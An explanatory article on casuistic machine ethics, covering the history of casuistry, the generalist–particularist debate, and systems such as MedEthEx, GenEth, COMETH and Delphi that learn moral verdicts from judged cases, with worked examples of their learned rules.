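# Casuistic machine ethics: learning ethical rules from expert judgements of cases

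## What it means to learn ethics from judged cases

Casuistic machine ethics is a way of building computer systems that make moral decisions. Designers collect cases that experts have judged, and a program learns from those verdicts how to decide new cases. The designers do not program a moral theory into the system. The approach is part of machine ethics, the field of research on making machines act acceptably toward the people they deal with.

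One medical case comes up repeatedly in this work. A patient refuses a treatment the doctor thinks they need, and the doctor must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, put versions of this question to five ethicists and found it more contested than questions about driving, rescue work or reminding people to take their medication. Medical ethicists often describe the conflict using four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* lists them as autonomy (people direct their own lives), beneficence (improve others' welfare), nonmaleficence (avoid harming others) and justice (give each person their due). Autonomy favours accepting the refusal, and concern for the patient's welfare favours trying again. The principles identify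 the relevant considerations but don't settle how much each one matters for this patient.

A judged case is a described situation together with the experts' verdict on it. Suppose a group of ethicists considers two patients. The first understands her illness and turns down a drug that would shorten a mild infection by a day. The ethicists would accept her decision. The second turns down a drug that would save his life, because he has confused it with one that once made him ill. The ethicists would try again to change his mind. The description of a case usually consists of features, which are morally relevant aspects of an action such as harm or respect for autonomy, often with a degree attached.

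The program first infers something general from the verdicts, such as the rule "try again if the harm is serious and the refusal rests on a mistake". It then applies the rule to a patient the ethicists never discussed, such as a woman who fully understands her situation and still refuses a life-saving drug. Under this rule, the doctor should accept her refusal. But the rule "try again whenever the harm is serious" fits the two judged cases just as well, and under that rule the doctor should try again. Two cases are not enough to show which rule the ethicists had in mind, or whether they had one.

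In machine learning, the judged cases that a program learns from are called training examples, and a case that played no part in the training, such as the third patient, is called an unseen case. A learner can go wrong on unseen cases in two ways. Suppose someone is looking after a friend's house plants, and the friend has gone through ten of them, saying whether each needs water today. A sitter who concludes that every plant needs water is underfitting. This rule is too crude for the distinctions the friend was drawing, and it is already wrong about the cactus on the windowsill. A sitter who notices that all the plants that need water happen to be in blue pots, and waters blue pots from then on, is overfitting. This rule is right about all ten plants but is no use for deciding whether to water any others.

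Under-learning is easier to catch than over-learning, because checking the rule against the training examples will usually reveal it. An over-learned rule fits those examples perfectly, so only unseen cases can reveal the error, and in ethics someone has to judge those cases too.

### Casuistry before computers

Casuistry is the practice of deciding a new moral case by comparing it with earlier cases whose verdicts people agree on. According to the encyclopedia entry *Casuistry*, the name comes from a Latin word for "event" and later "case", and seventeenth-century critics coined it as an insult for what theologians of the time called cases of conscience. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin blamed much of casuistry's bad reputation on Blaise Pascal, whose *Lettres provinciales* of 1656–57 attacked Jesuit casuists for being too lenient with rich and high-born penitents. Toulmin (1982), in *Equity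 and Principles*, granted that Pascal had a point about the abuse but objected that he had used it as a reason to reject the whole method.

Toulmin came to the subject in the mid-1970s, when he worked with a National Commission that the United States Congress had set up to say when researchers may experiment on human subjects, including young children and prisoners. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. They came close to agreement on almost every question as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it in detail with clearer ones, though many onlookers had expected them to agree on nothing. But they disagreed about which principles justified their recommendations, with the Catholics citing Catholic principles and the humanists citing humanist ones. Toulmin concluded that the commissioners were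 surer of their verdicts than of the principles from which the verdicts supposedly followed.

This matters for the machine version because it needs experts to agree about cases, but not about theory. But it is the experience of only one committee, as told by someone who worked with it.

Toulmin later wrote *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), a history and defence of the method, with Albert Jonsen, who had also been involved in the Commission's work. In their account, the casuist starts from a paradigm case, an example of cruelty, fairness or lying so plain that a small child can recognise it, and moves step by step to harder cases. Toulmin's own hard case was whether doctors may inject a group of five-year-olds with an experimental vaccine that could benefit countless other children. In *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, Jonsen (1991) described the procedure as placing the new case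 in a series of similar ones and judging it by its similarities to a paradigm and its differences from it. He added that unprecedented circumstances can turn a marginal case into a new paradigm.

James Gaffney was not fully persuaded by *The Abuse of Casuistry*. In a 1990 review, he wrote that Jonsen and Toulmin seemed to have no doubt that the Commission's consensus was correct, but gave readers no reason to share that confidence. The same objection applies to machines, because a program that learns from verdicts can at best reproduce what the experts agree on, including any mistakes they share. Gaffney also doubted that the method works for questions about large institutions and economic arrangements, since these do not come in sets of closely similar cases. He found the name odd too, because dictionaries define casuistry as applying general rules to particular cases, whereas the Commission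 started with cases, then found solutions, and only afterwards arrived at principles. Programs that infer rules from verdicts work in the same order as the Commission.

### Whether there are rules to find

Inferring a rule from cases only makes sense if the cases have enough in common for a rule to capture. Philosophers disagree about whether they do. Generalists hold that moral thinking depends on general principles. Particularists deny this, and the strictest think there are no defensible moral principles.

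"Principle" can mean two things in this dispute. An absolute principle holds that every action of some type is wrong overall, whatever else is true of it. A weaker, contributory principle holds that a feature of an action, such as breaking a promise, always counts for or against it, though other considerations may outweigh that feature. W. D. Ross set out the classic theory of contributory principles in 1930, with a list of what he called prima facie duties, including keeping promises, acting justly and not causing harm. Any program that always counts harm against an action and respect for autonomy in its favour has something like Ross's view built into it.

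Particularists reject even the weaker kind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another and a reason against it in a third, a view he calls the holism of reasons. The fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it at dinner and a reason to keep quiet at a funeral. Being considerate usually makes an action better, but it does not make wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow any better. If Dancy is right, a learned rule could match every training example and still fail on the next case because some feature counts differently there.

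Dancy still thinks past cases are useful, because they show what sort of difference a feature can make, so an experienced judge knows what to look for. But the judge may not reason that a feature must matter in a new case because it mattered in an earlier one.

Generalists can answer by writing the exceptions into the principle, for example that a promise counts unless what one promised was immoral or someone extracted the promise by force. Dancy replies that the list of exceptions has no obvious end. Adding a new exception for every awkward example also tends to be a sign of overfitting. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have a better answer, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). They accept for the sake of argument that reasons vary with context, but point out that the variation may itself be regular. They argue that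 it would be hard to explain how people with good moral judgment cope with unfamiliar situations unless a limited number of considerations can count as reasons and a limited number of conditions determine when they do. Their critics respond that real moral wisdom is more limited and may well fail in utterly novel circumstances.

A designer does not have to wait for philosophers to settle the debate between generalists and particularists. A program that handles refusals of treatment needs the verdicts to follow a pattern only within that domain, which is a much smaller assumption than generalism about all of morality. But the more often a feature counts for an action in one context and against it in another, the more cases the experts must judge before a program can find the pattern. A thoroughgoing particularist machine would be hard to build, because it would have to either train on every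 possible case, which is impossible, or extrapolate without generalising, which Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) call highly challenging in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. In their survey of 48 systems, they judge that methods which compare a new case directly with stored ones come closest to such a machine.

### The objection of 2016

In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) give a good short statement of what might be wrong with learning ethics from judged cases. Before presenting a model of how agents (programs that act on their own) could judge one another's conduct, they sort the existing ways to build an ethical agent into four categories.

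In ethics by design, the designer analyses in advance every situation the agent may meet and programs a safe response to each. Cointe and colleagues give the example of an armed drone that follows the military rules of engagement. This approach can be direct and safe, but the agent contains no general ethical concepts that anyone could inspect or compare. Logic-based ethics translates a known principle, such as Kant's categorical imperative, into a logic program. This makes the principle explicit, but the agent can judge options only by that principle. Cognitive architectures represent everything explicitly, including beliefs, desires, intentions and sometimes emotions. Such agents can justify their decisions, but according to Cointe and colleagues, none of them could yet reason about the ethics of other agents.

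The remaining way is casuistry, to which they give five sentences. They define it by the two steps described above, inferring rules from a large set of expert judgments and then using the rules to produce behaviour. They credit it with an architecture that would serve in any field of application. Then they make four charges:

1. Human experts still have to describe many situations.
2. The agent's ethical behaviour is "still not guaranteed (due to under- or over-learning)".
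3. The agent's knowledge is not explicitly described, and it reasons "by proximity and not deduction".
4. As a consequence, agents with different desires and principles will still find it difficult to cooperate.

The third charge concerns the difference between deduction and reasoning by proximity. Deduction derives a verdict from stated rules and facts, so the verdict must be correct if they are. Reasoning by proximity gives a new case the verdict of the stored cases it most resembles. For the woman who knowingly refuses a life-saving drug, a program of this kind would calculate whether she is more like the patient with the mild infection or the one who confused two drugs. The result depends on how the program measures similarity, and nobody can check the verdict against a stated rule. According to Cointe and colleagues, an agent can understand the ethics of others only if it explicitly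 represents its own, so the lack of stated rules also causes the difficulty over cooperation.

They report no experiment to support these charges, which serve mainly to motivate their own model, with its explicit values, rules and principles. That does not make the charges wrong. The worry about guarantees is a standard one, and four years later Tolmeijer and colleagues also warned that a machine trained on labelled data may learn the wrong rules, or may not extend reliably to cases unlike its examples. The complaint about the lack of deduction is more debatable. Toulmin maintained that practical reasoning in ethics is never a matter of formal deduction from axioms, and that the best anyone can do is weigh considerations against one another.

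### Two uses of one word

The passage's third criticism does not easily apply to a program that fits the passage's own definition. An agent that has inferred rules and uses them to decide new cases can have explicit knowledge, and applying a rule to the facts of a case is deduction.

The explanation seems to be that the authors had Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson in mind, since their only reference for casuistry is the Andersons' 2015 article, subtitled "a case-supported principle-based paradigm". A year earlier, however, the Andersons had used the word for other people's work, defining casuistry as a branch of applied ethics that avoids principles and draws parallels with settled cases. Their examples were Marcello Guarini's neural network, which classifies acts of killing and letting die, and Bruce McLaren's program for engineering ethics, which finds earlier cases and principles relevant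 to a new dilemma. The Andersons' own programs use expert verdicts to arrive at explicit principles, and they said that case-based reasoning would not produce the distillation they wanted. A recent survey, *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), divides the work similarly, placing the Andersons' medical programs under rules and McLaren's early work under examples from experts.

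Casuistic machine ethics covers two kinds of system, both of which take their moral content from experts' verdicts on cases. One learns explicit rules from those verdicts, and the other judges new cases by their resemblance to old ones. The criticism that these systems reason by proximity fits the second kind much better than the first. Neither kind guarantees correct verdicts on new cases, and Anderson and Anderson call their own system's verdicts on untested cases "provisional". Both also need expert labour, since someone must choose the cases and find experts willing to judge them before either kind can learn anything.

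## Choosing the cases and obtaining the verdicts

The choice of cases, judges and features limits what a program can learn. If the case descriptions leave out something that affected the verdicts, the program cannot recover it. The designers also need a plan for disagreements among the judges.

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson explain on their project website, Machine Ethics, that they first find cases where people generally agree about the better action, then work out from those cases which features and duties matter. Their first data set covered competent adults who refuse treatment. They scored each of the health worker's two options from −2 to 2 on the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy, with negative scores for violations. The scheme allowed only 18 different cases. The Andersons took the verdicts from a published discussion of similar cases by the philosophers Allen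 Buchanan and Dan Brock, rather than asking a panel, and assumed that bioethicists would agree.

### Describing a case in numbers

The Andersons' later program, GenEth, uses the same kind of description but has no fixed list of features. An ethicist enters a case, names the features, gives each one a degree and states which action is better. In one of their examples, a driver is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital, and the ethicist has to say whether the car should take over the controls.

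| Duty | Car takes over | Driver stays in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Keep within the speed limit | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The last column contains the duty differentials, which show how much better one action satisfies each duty than the other. The ethicist thinks the driver should stay in control, so the program subtracts the scores for taking over from the scores for leaving the driver alone. It then learns from the result, (2, −2, 2).

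Those numbers contain no information specific to hospitals. Subtracting also loses information, because a choice between a good option and a slightly better one can produce the same numbers as a choice between a terrible option and a slightly less terrible one. Anderson and Anderson deliberately leave out probability and timing too. In their view, these affect the values of the features but are not features themselves, so another part of the system has to account for them. Whoever scores the harm to a patient as 1 or 2 has therefore already made a moral decision about how much a small risk of death should count.

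### Identical descriptions, opposite verdicts

Suppose two patients refuse an operation on an infected foot. Both cases score 1 for the harm of refusing and 1 for the patient's understanding. The ethicists would accept the first patient's refusal but try again to persuade the second patient. No rule that uses only these two scores can reproduce both verdicts.

When the designer asks how the two cases differ, the ethicists might say that the second patient's son answered every question for her. In that case the description is missing a feature, such as pressure from other people. Or they might say that the first patient stands to lose a toe and the second a leg. In that case the features are adequate, but the scale for harm is too coarse, and the second patient should be scored 2 for harm.

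GenEth can detect such a clash automatically, and the ethicist then adds a feature or widens a scale, so the description grows as cases are added. In the driving examples, the first two cases needed no score for speeding or for harm to people, but the hospital case required both. The next case involved a bale of hay in the road and another vehicle close behind. Both options scored badly on avoiding a collision, but one was worse than the other, so the scale had to run from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1.

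A third possible explanation for a clash is that one of the verdicts is wrong. Anderson and Anderson's argument for changing the description only works if both verdicts are correct, and the program cannot check that. A designer who adds a feature after every clash will build the experts' mistakes into the description, which is one cause of over-learning. The method can also overlook a missing feature, because it detects one only if two cases with different verdicts have the same description. With six cases and five features, that may never happen.

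### When experts disagree

Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. They accept that ethicists may not reach a consensus in some domains, but they expect one in many areas where autonomous machines are likely to work, because they think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. They still expected this in the 2018 journal version of their work.

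One objection to leaving out contested cases is that they are the hardest ones, where people most want help. The Andersons responded that one such case, refusal of treatment, is too ethically sensitive for anyone to expect a machine to handle. This restriction is reasonable, but it rules out much of what a hospital might want from such a system. The machine could also still be given a contested case after training, so it would need some way to recognise the case and pass it to a person.

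The Andersons reply, in part, that writing cases down in this form shows where a disagreement lies. Two ethicists who disagree about a refusal may have listed different features, perhaps because only one noticed the son. They may have given the same feature different degrees, or they may agree on the description but weigh autonomy against harm differently. Another look at the patient's notes may settle a disagreement about features or degrees. A disagreement about weights is harder to settle, even once it has been identified. The Andersons also suggest, though only as a possible extension, that each clause of a learned rule could carry a degree of certainty, perhaps based on how large a majority supported the verdicts behind it. A system could then learn from contested cases without treating them as settled.

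Other developers have started with difficult cases. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a system that advises on whether to start, continue or withdraw a treatment. It was trained on 69 complex cases that had come before clinical ethics committees and then appeared in the medical ethics literature. The case descriptions included the patient's age, capacity to make decisions and willingness to take risks, the likely good and bad effects of the treatment, and whether an advance directive applied. A doctor could look up or estimate most of these more easily than a score for "respect for autonomy". Using published cases also avoids the need to find a new panel. But cases usually reach a committee because they are difficult, so a collection of them may contain few of the routine refusals that a doctor sees every week.

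### Asking the public

Researchers who choose the experts also partly choose whose ethics the machine will learn. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give this as a reason to learn from many ordinary people instead. They trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million crowd judgments, and argue that this reduces the influence of the researchers' own values, though it does not remove it completely.

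Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) collected verdicts on a much smaller scale. In *Morality is Contextual*, they built a system called COMETH to learn how context changes people's verdicts on the same kind of action. They chose six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. Using GPT-4 and their own rewriting, they produced 300 short scenarios, 50 for each action. They then surveyed 101 people online, most of them Spanish or French, in six groups that each judged a different set of 50 scenarios. Participants chose between blame, neutral and support for every scenario, so each scenario received about 17 verdicts.

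In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. About 59% of the participants who saw it supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. A majority vote would record only "support", but COMETH keeps all three proportions. For each action, it sorts the scenarios into groups called contexts, so that scenarios in the same context drew a similar spread of verdicts. To decide whether a new scenario belongs in an existing context, it calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another:

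D = Σ p(r) log [p(r) / q(r)]

Here r runs over the three verdicts, p(r) is the share of participants who gave verdict r on the new scenario, and q(r) is the share in the context. COMETH adds the scenario to the context with the smallest divergence if that divergence is below 0.12, and otherwise creates a new context. The context that contains the farmer has average shares of about 59% support, 33% neutral and 8% blame, which gives a divergence of about 0.06.

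COMETH, like GenEth, treats differing verdicts on similar actions as a sign that something else about the situations matters. But in GenEth an ethicist names the features as the cases come in, whereas in COMETH a language model proposes them after the grouping. The proposed features can be wrong. Those recorded for the farmer scenario include "Armed attacker", although the scenario does not mention the stranger having a weapon.

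COMETH's predictions matched the majority verdict about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when Morlat and colleagues asked the same language models directly. That baseline is weak, since guessing at random among three verdicts would be right a third of the time. The models were also fairly small, and their direct answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Agreement was higher for euthanasia and killing to protect someone than for protest and stealing. Morlat and colleagues acknowledge that scoring against the majority hides real ambiguity, which a system that could decline to answer would reflect better.

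### Objections to learning from a crowd

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, criticise training a machine on the public's moral verdicts. Their main target is Delphi. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close to the true figure. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that someone could check. They argue that moral questions have no answer that can be checked in this way, so the average only shows what most people currently think. They point out that most people in some parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma people, and a model trained on their verdicts could learn the prejudice as if it were correct.

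They also argue that ethics develops through disagreement, as it did over slavery, and that a fixed set of verdicts leaves no room to argue back. They call the result "populism without democracy". Nobody is clearly responsible for it either, because the crowdworkers can't control how the model uses their answers.

Some of their complaints are about the data. Where the sources reported demographics, the people who judged Delphi's training examples were overwhelmingly white and American. The examples were short texts with little context, and in one experiment people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, an earlier version of the critique, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) add that a demographically mixed group might still hold similar moral views. They also found that the data mixed moral judgments with other kinds. For example,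 drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is unwise but not unethical. Better data collection could fix much of this but would not answer the objection about averages.

The Delphi team replied in a revised version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), using an analogy much like the ox. The average of many people's guesses at the number of marbles in a jar may be close to the right number, and if there are objective moral truths, averaging moral judgments may approach them in the same way. If there are none, the average still describes the morality that people share. But averaging cancels only errors that differ from person to person, so it doesn't remove shared prejudice. Jiang and colleagues accept that learning from crowds needs constraints from general principles of justice to correct such prejudice.

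Talat and colleagues also claim that a model that gives moral judgments is telling people what to do, whatever its makers intend. The Delphi team compares its model to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. The comparison is fair for a program that only predicts what people would say, but it doesn't justify a machine that acts on its predictions. The team says that nobody should use Delphi to make real decisions.

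The Delphi team has a better answer to the problem of conflicting verdicts. Talat and colleagues hold that moral disagreement is normal in a survey, but that a guide to conduct built from conflicting verdicts would contradict itself. The team replies that the final principles have to be consistent, but the judgments people start from do not. Scientists often begin with conflicting measurements, and philosophers use reflective equilibrium, revising principles and judgments about cases until the two fit together. Adding a feature to GenEth after verdicts clash is a small step of this kind. But someone has to make the revisions, and the team admits that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies in quite the way this method requires.

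### Splitting the work between experts and the public

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose giving experts and the public different jobs in building collections of judged cases that language models can use as precedents. They tried the procedure on legal advice. Each case is a question that someone might ask an AI system, and the verdict is about which kinds of answer would be appropriate.

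The procedure starts with a small number of seed cases. Feng and colleagues collected 33, many from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In one, the owner of a popular mobile game that shows ads and sells users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

Experts then say what the right kind of answer depends on. Twenty legal experts met in six online workshops in August 2023. They considered five types of response: a warning about content rules, a refusal with advice to see a professional, general advice, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operates, what data it collects, whether its ad providers also collect data, what its terms of service say, and whether children play the game. Feng and colleagues call these considerations dimensions, and they serve the same purpose as features.

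GPT-4 then writes variants of each seed case, changing one dimension at a time. When Feng and colleagues asked for three variants about the ad providers, it wrote one where the providers collect no data, one where they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one where they share it with the game company.

In the final step, members of the public take part as crowdworkers. Each worker sees a case with five possible responses and rates each response from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. Workers can also edit variants that are vague or make no sense. Feng and colleagues note that a case makes a poor precedent if people have no firm view about it.

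They carried out the first two steps and produced sample variants for the third. They describe the public's part in detail but report no results from it. They had not yet tested whether a finished repository would improve a language model's answers. *Case Law Grounding* (2023), by two of the same researchers, focuses instead on using precedents. In it, a human annotator or a language model finds relevant past cases, selects the best precedents and then makes a decision.

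### Who should judge, and at what cost

The main advantage of experts is that they can explain what makes two similar cases different, which a designer needs to know when verdicts clash. Someone without legal training might not think to ask whether children play the game. But a small group from one profession may share blind spots, and its members may not be the people affected by the machine's decisions. Surveys of the public can supply many more verdicts and show how divided opinion is. However, they are only as representative as their participants, and neither 101 mostly Spanish and French volunteers nor a group of American crowdworkers represents the public as a whole.

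For refusals of treatment, a mixed panel seems best. Doctors and ethicists could name the features, and patients could join them in judging the cases. This suggestion is based on each group's strengths, not on experiments, since none of these projects gave the same cases to experts and the public and compared how well their verdicts worked.

In 2016, Cointe and colleagues complained that human experts must describe many situations. A language model can now draft hundreds of cases with little effort, and Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 to write variants because doing so by hand is slow and laborious. People still have to judge the cases, and each new one adds to that work. COMETH's 300 scenarios required about 5,000 individual verdicts. A language model could supply the verdicts too, but then the system would learn its ethics from the model instead of the experts.

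Machine-drafted cases may also fail to reveal considerations that the experts forgot to mention. The variants of the mobile game case differ mainly in what the ad providers do, so comparing their verdicts can show whether the providers' conduct matters but is unlikely to reveal other considerations. Someone who knows the field still has to read the drafts and think about what is missing.

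## Learning explicit rules from a handful of cases

The Andersons' data set on refused treatment allows 18 cases, and their program MedEthEx learned a rule covering all of them from four. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the program in enough detail for a reader to check its results by hand.

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules from positive and negative examples. The learned rule should be complete, meaning it covers every positive example, and consistent, meaning it covers no negative one. In MedEthEx, each example compares two actions, and the rule covers an example if, under the rule, the first action is ethically better than the second.

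### The 18 possible refusals

Each of the doctor's options, accepting the refusal and trying again, gets a score for nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy.

For nonmaleficence, the scores depend on how much harm the treatment would prevent. If the harm is severe, trying again scores 2 and accepting scores −2. If there is some harm, the scores are 1 and −1, and if there is none, both actions score 0. Beneficence is scored the same way, but by how much the treatment would improve the patient's quality of life.

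Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy, because it challenges the patient's decision without forcing treatment on anyone. Accepting scores 2 if the doctor believes the decision is fully autonomous and 1 if not. A fully autonomous decision must meet three conditions. The patient must understand the situation and the likely consequences of refusing. The decision must be free enough of outside constraints, such as pressure from relatives or a lack of money. It must also be free enough of inner constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication or an irrational fear that will probably pass.

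With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. MedEthEx trained on these four:

1. A patient has an infection that will probably kill him. He refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it, because of long-standing religious beliefs.
2. A patient has a virus that must run its course. He refuses a drug that could only ease some of the symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe.
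3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he does not have cancer.
4. A patient refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a very large noncancerous growth from his face. The growth has damaged his career and social life, and the doctor thinks he is refusing because he is depressed.

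The ethicists would accept the first two refusals and try again with the other two patients. The table lists the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Better action | Duty differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
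| 4 | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

Each duty differential is the better action's score minus the other action's score. In case 1, it is 2 − (−1) = 3 for autonomy and −2 − 2 = −4 for each of the other two duties. These four sets of differentials are the positive examples. The program makes a negative example from each set by reversing the subtraction, which flips all the signs. The negative example for case 1 is (4, 4, −3), which the rule must not cover because trying again is not the better action.

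### The four clauses

MedEthEx learned a rule with four clauses. Each clause sets a lower bound for each of the three duty differentials and holds if all three reach their bounds. One action is better than another if any clause holds.

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Cases newly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ≥ −4 | ≥ −4 | ≥ 3 | 9 |
| 2 | ≥ −1 | ≥ −3 | ≥ −1 | 2 |
| 3 | ≥ 1 | ≥ −4 | ≥ −2 | 6 |
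| 4 | ≥ −4 | ≥ 3 | ≥ −2 | 1 |

A bound of −4 has no effect, since no differential can be lower than that. Clause 1 therefore depends on autonomy alone.

For the cancer patient in case 3, the program tests whether trying again is better than accepting by checking (2, 2, −2) against the clauses. Clauses 1 and 2 fail because −2 is below their bounds for autonomy. Clause 3 holds, since 2 ≥ 1, 2 ≥ −4 and −2 ≥ −2, so trying again is better. The program then checks the reverse comparison, (−2, −2, 2). Clause 1 fails because it requires at least 3 for autonomy. Clauses 2 and 3 fail on nonmaleficence, where −2 is below their bounds of −1 and 1, and clause 4 fails on beneficence, where −2 is below 3. The rule therefore recommends only trying again.

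In words, the doctor should try again if the refusal is flawed, meaning not fully autonomous, and either the treatment would prevent any harm or the patient would lose a large benefit. Otherwise the doctor should accept. Clause 1 covers the nine fully autonomous refusals, regardless of harm or benefit. Clause 2 covers the two flawed refusals that the doctor should still accept, where there is no preventable harm and little or no benefit to lose. Clause 3 covers the six flawed refusals that would lead to preventable harm. Clause 4 covers the remaining case, a flawed refusal with no preventable harm but a large loss of benefit.

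Under this rule, the doctor should accept the refusal of the woman who fully understands her situation and does not want a life-saving drug. Anderson and colleagues find the rule philosophically interesting because any preventable harm is enough to justify trying again, while a loss of benefit has to be large. This agrees with Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good.

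A doctor using MedEthEx does not need to know the scoring scheme. The program asks questions about the patient, using knowledge from ethicists about this kind of dilemma, and converts the answers into scores. It then tests whether the first action is preferable to the second, and the second to the first, and reports the better one, if there is one.

### How the program finds its clauses

Anderson and Anderson set out the learning procedure step by step for GenEth, which produces rules of the same form:

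1. Start with one clause whose lower bounds are all as low as possible. It covers every comparison, including the negative cases.
2. Raise the bounds until the clause covers no negative cases.
3. If this leaves some positive cases uncovered, add another clause with the lowest possible bounds, and raise them until it covers no negative case but at least one of the missing positive ones.
4. Repeat the third step until every positive case has a clause that covers it.

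In their first driving case, for example, an object is in the driver's lane, and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist thinks that the driver should stay in control. The features at this stage are preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, in that order. The two options differ only in autonomy, so the positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative one is (0, 0, −2). The starting clause, with bounds of (−2, −2, −2), covers both. Raising the autonomy bound to −1 is enough to exclude the negative case.

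In the second case the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist thinks that the car should take over. The positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative one is (0, −2, 2). The rule from the first case gets both wrong. GenEth starts again from the lowest bounds and raises them to (−2, −1, −1). This clause excludes both negative cases but loses the new positive one, so GenEth adds a second clause, (−2, 1, −2). The rule is now:

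- staying in lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1, or
- staying in lane ≥ 1.

The third case is the driver speeding to a hospital. It introduces two more features, but the existing rule already gives the right verdict and stays the same. The fourth case, with the bale of hay, does change the rule. The ethicist wants the car to take over, but the existing rule would favour the driver, because the options don't differ in lane-keeping and leaving the driver in control scores higher on autonomy. GenEth adds a limit on harm to the first clause and a new clause about collisions. In the last two cases, a driver is going far over the speed limit for no good reason, and another is about to hit a pedestrian and has not started to brake. The car should take over in both. From all six cases GenEth learned five clauses:

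1. staying in lane ≥ 1, or
2. preventing a collision ≥ 1, or
3. preventing imminent harm to people ≥ 1, or
4. keeping within the speed limit ≥ 1 and preventing harm ≥ −1, or
5. staying in lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, keeping within the speed limit ≥ −1 and preventing harm ≥ −1.

Clause 4 lets the car stop a driver from speeding, unless this would greatly increase the danger to someone. The condition about harm comes from the hospital case. Without it, the car would also take over from the driver who is rushing a passenger to hospital. Clause 5 leaves the driver in control when this has little or no negative effect on lane-keeping, speed or safety.

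A shorter rule would also fit the six cases. Clause 2, which concerns collisions, is there only for the hay bale case, and that case also satisfies clause 3, so deleting clause 2 would not change any of the six verdicts. GenEth builds its clauses one at a time and does not remove those that later ones make unnecessary. Anderson and Anderson do not present GenEth's rule as a complete guide to assisted driving, and they expect further cases to refine it.

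Such a rule can also choose among more than two actions, because the program can compare them in pairs and sort them. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a version of GenEth connected to a simulated Nao robot, a small humanoid. The robot had six possible actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer of a problem. Rules tend to be longer when there are more features, and *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) uses one with ten clauses. If no clause favours one of two actions over the other, the agent has no ethical reason to choose between them.

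### Why use clauses instead of weights?

A simpler method would be to give each duty a weight, multiply each score by its weight and choose the action with the larger total. MedEthEx does not add up scores, and no set of weights could reproduce its four training verdicts. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, say that MedEthEx uses this method, but they seem to be describing W.D., an earlier program by the team that built MedEthEx.

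To see why, let n, b and a be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. In each case the weighted differentials must add up to more than zero, which gives four conditions:

- Case 1: 3a > 4(n + b)
- Case 2: a > b
- Case 3: n + b > a
- Case 4: 2b > a

Cases 2 and 4 together require 2b > b, so b must be positive, and a must be positive because it is larger than b. Case 3 requires 4(n + b) > 4a, and case 1 requires 3a > 4(n + b). Together they require 3a > 4a, which is impossible when a is positive.

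But this result depends on the scoring scale. The ethicists treat full autonomy as decisive, yet it adds only one point to the score for accepting. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead of 2, weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would give the right verdict in all 18 cases. Lower bounds are less sensitive to the choice of scale, because it matters only whether a differential reaches its bound, not by how much. This is an advantage when nobody knows how many points an autonomous decision should get.

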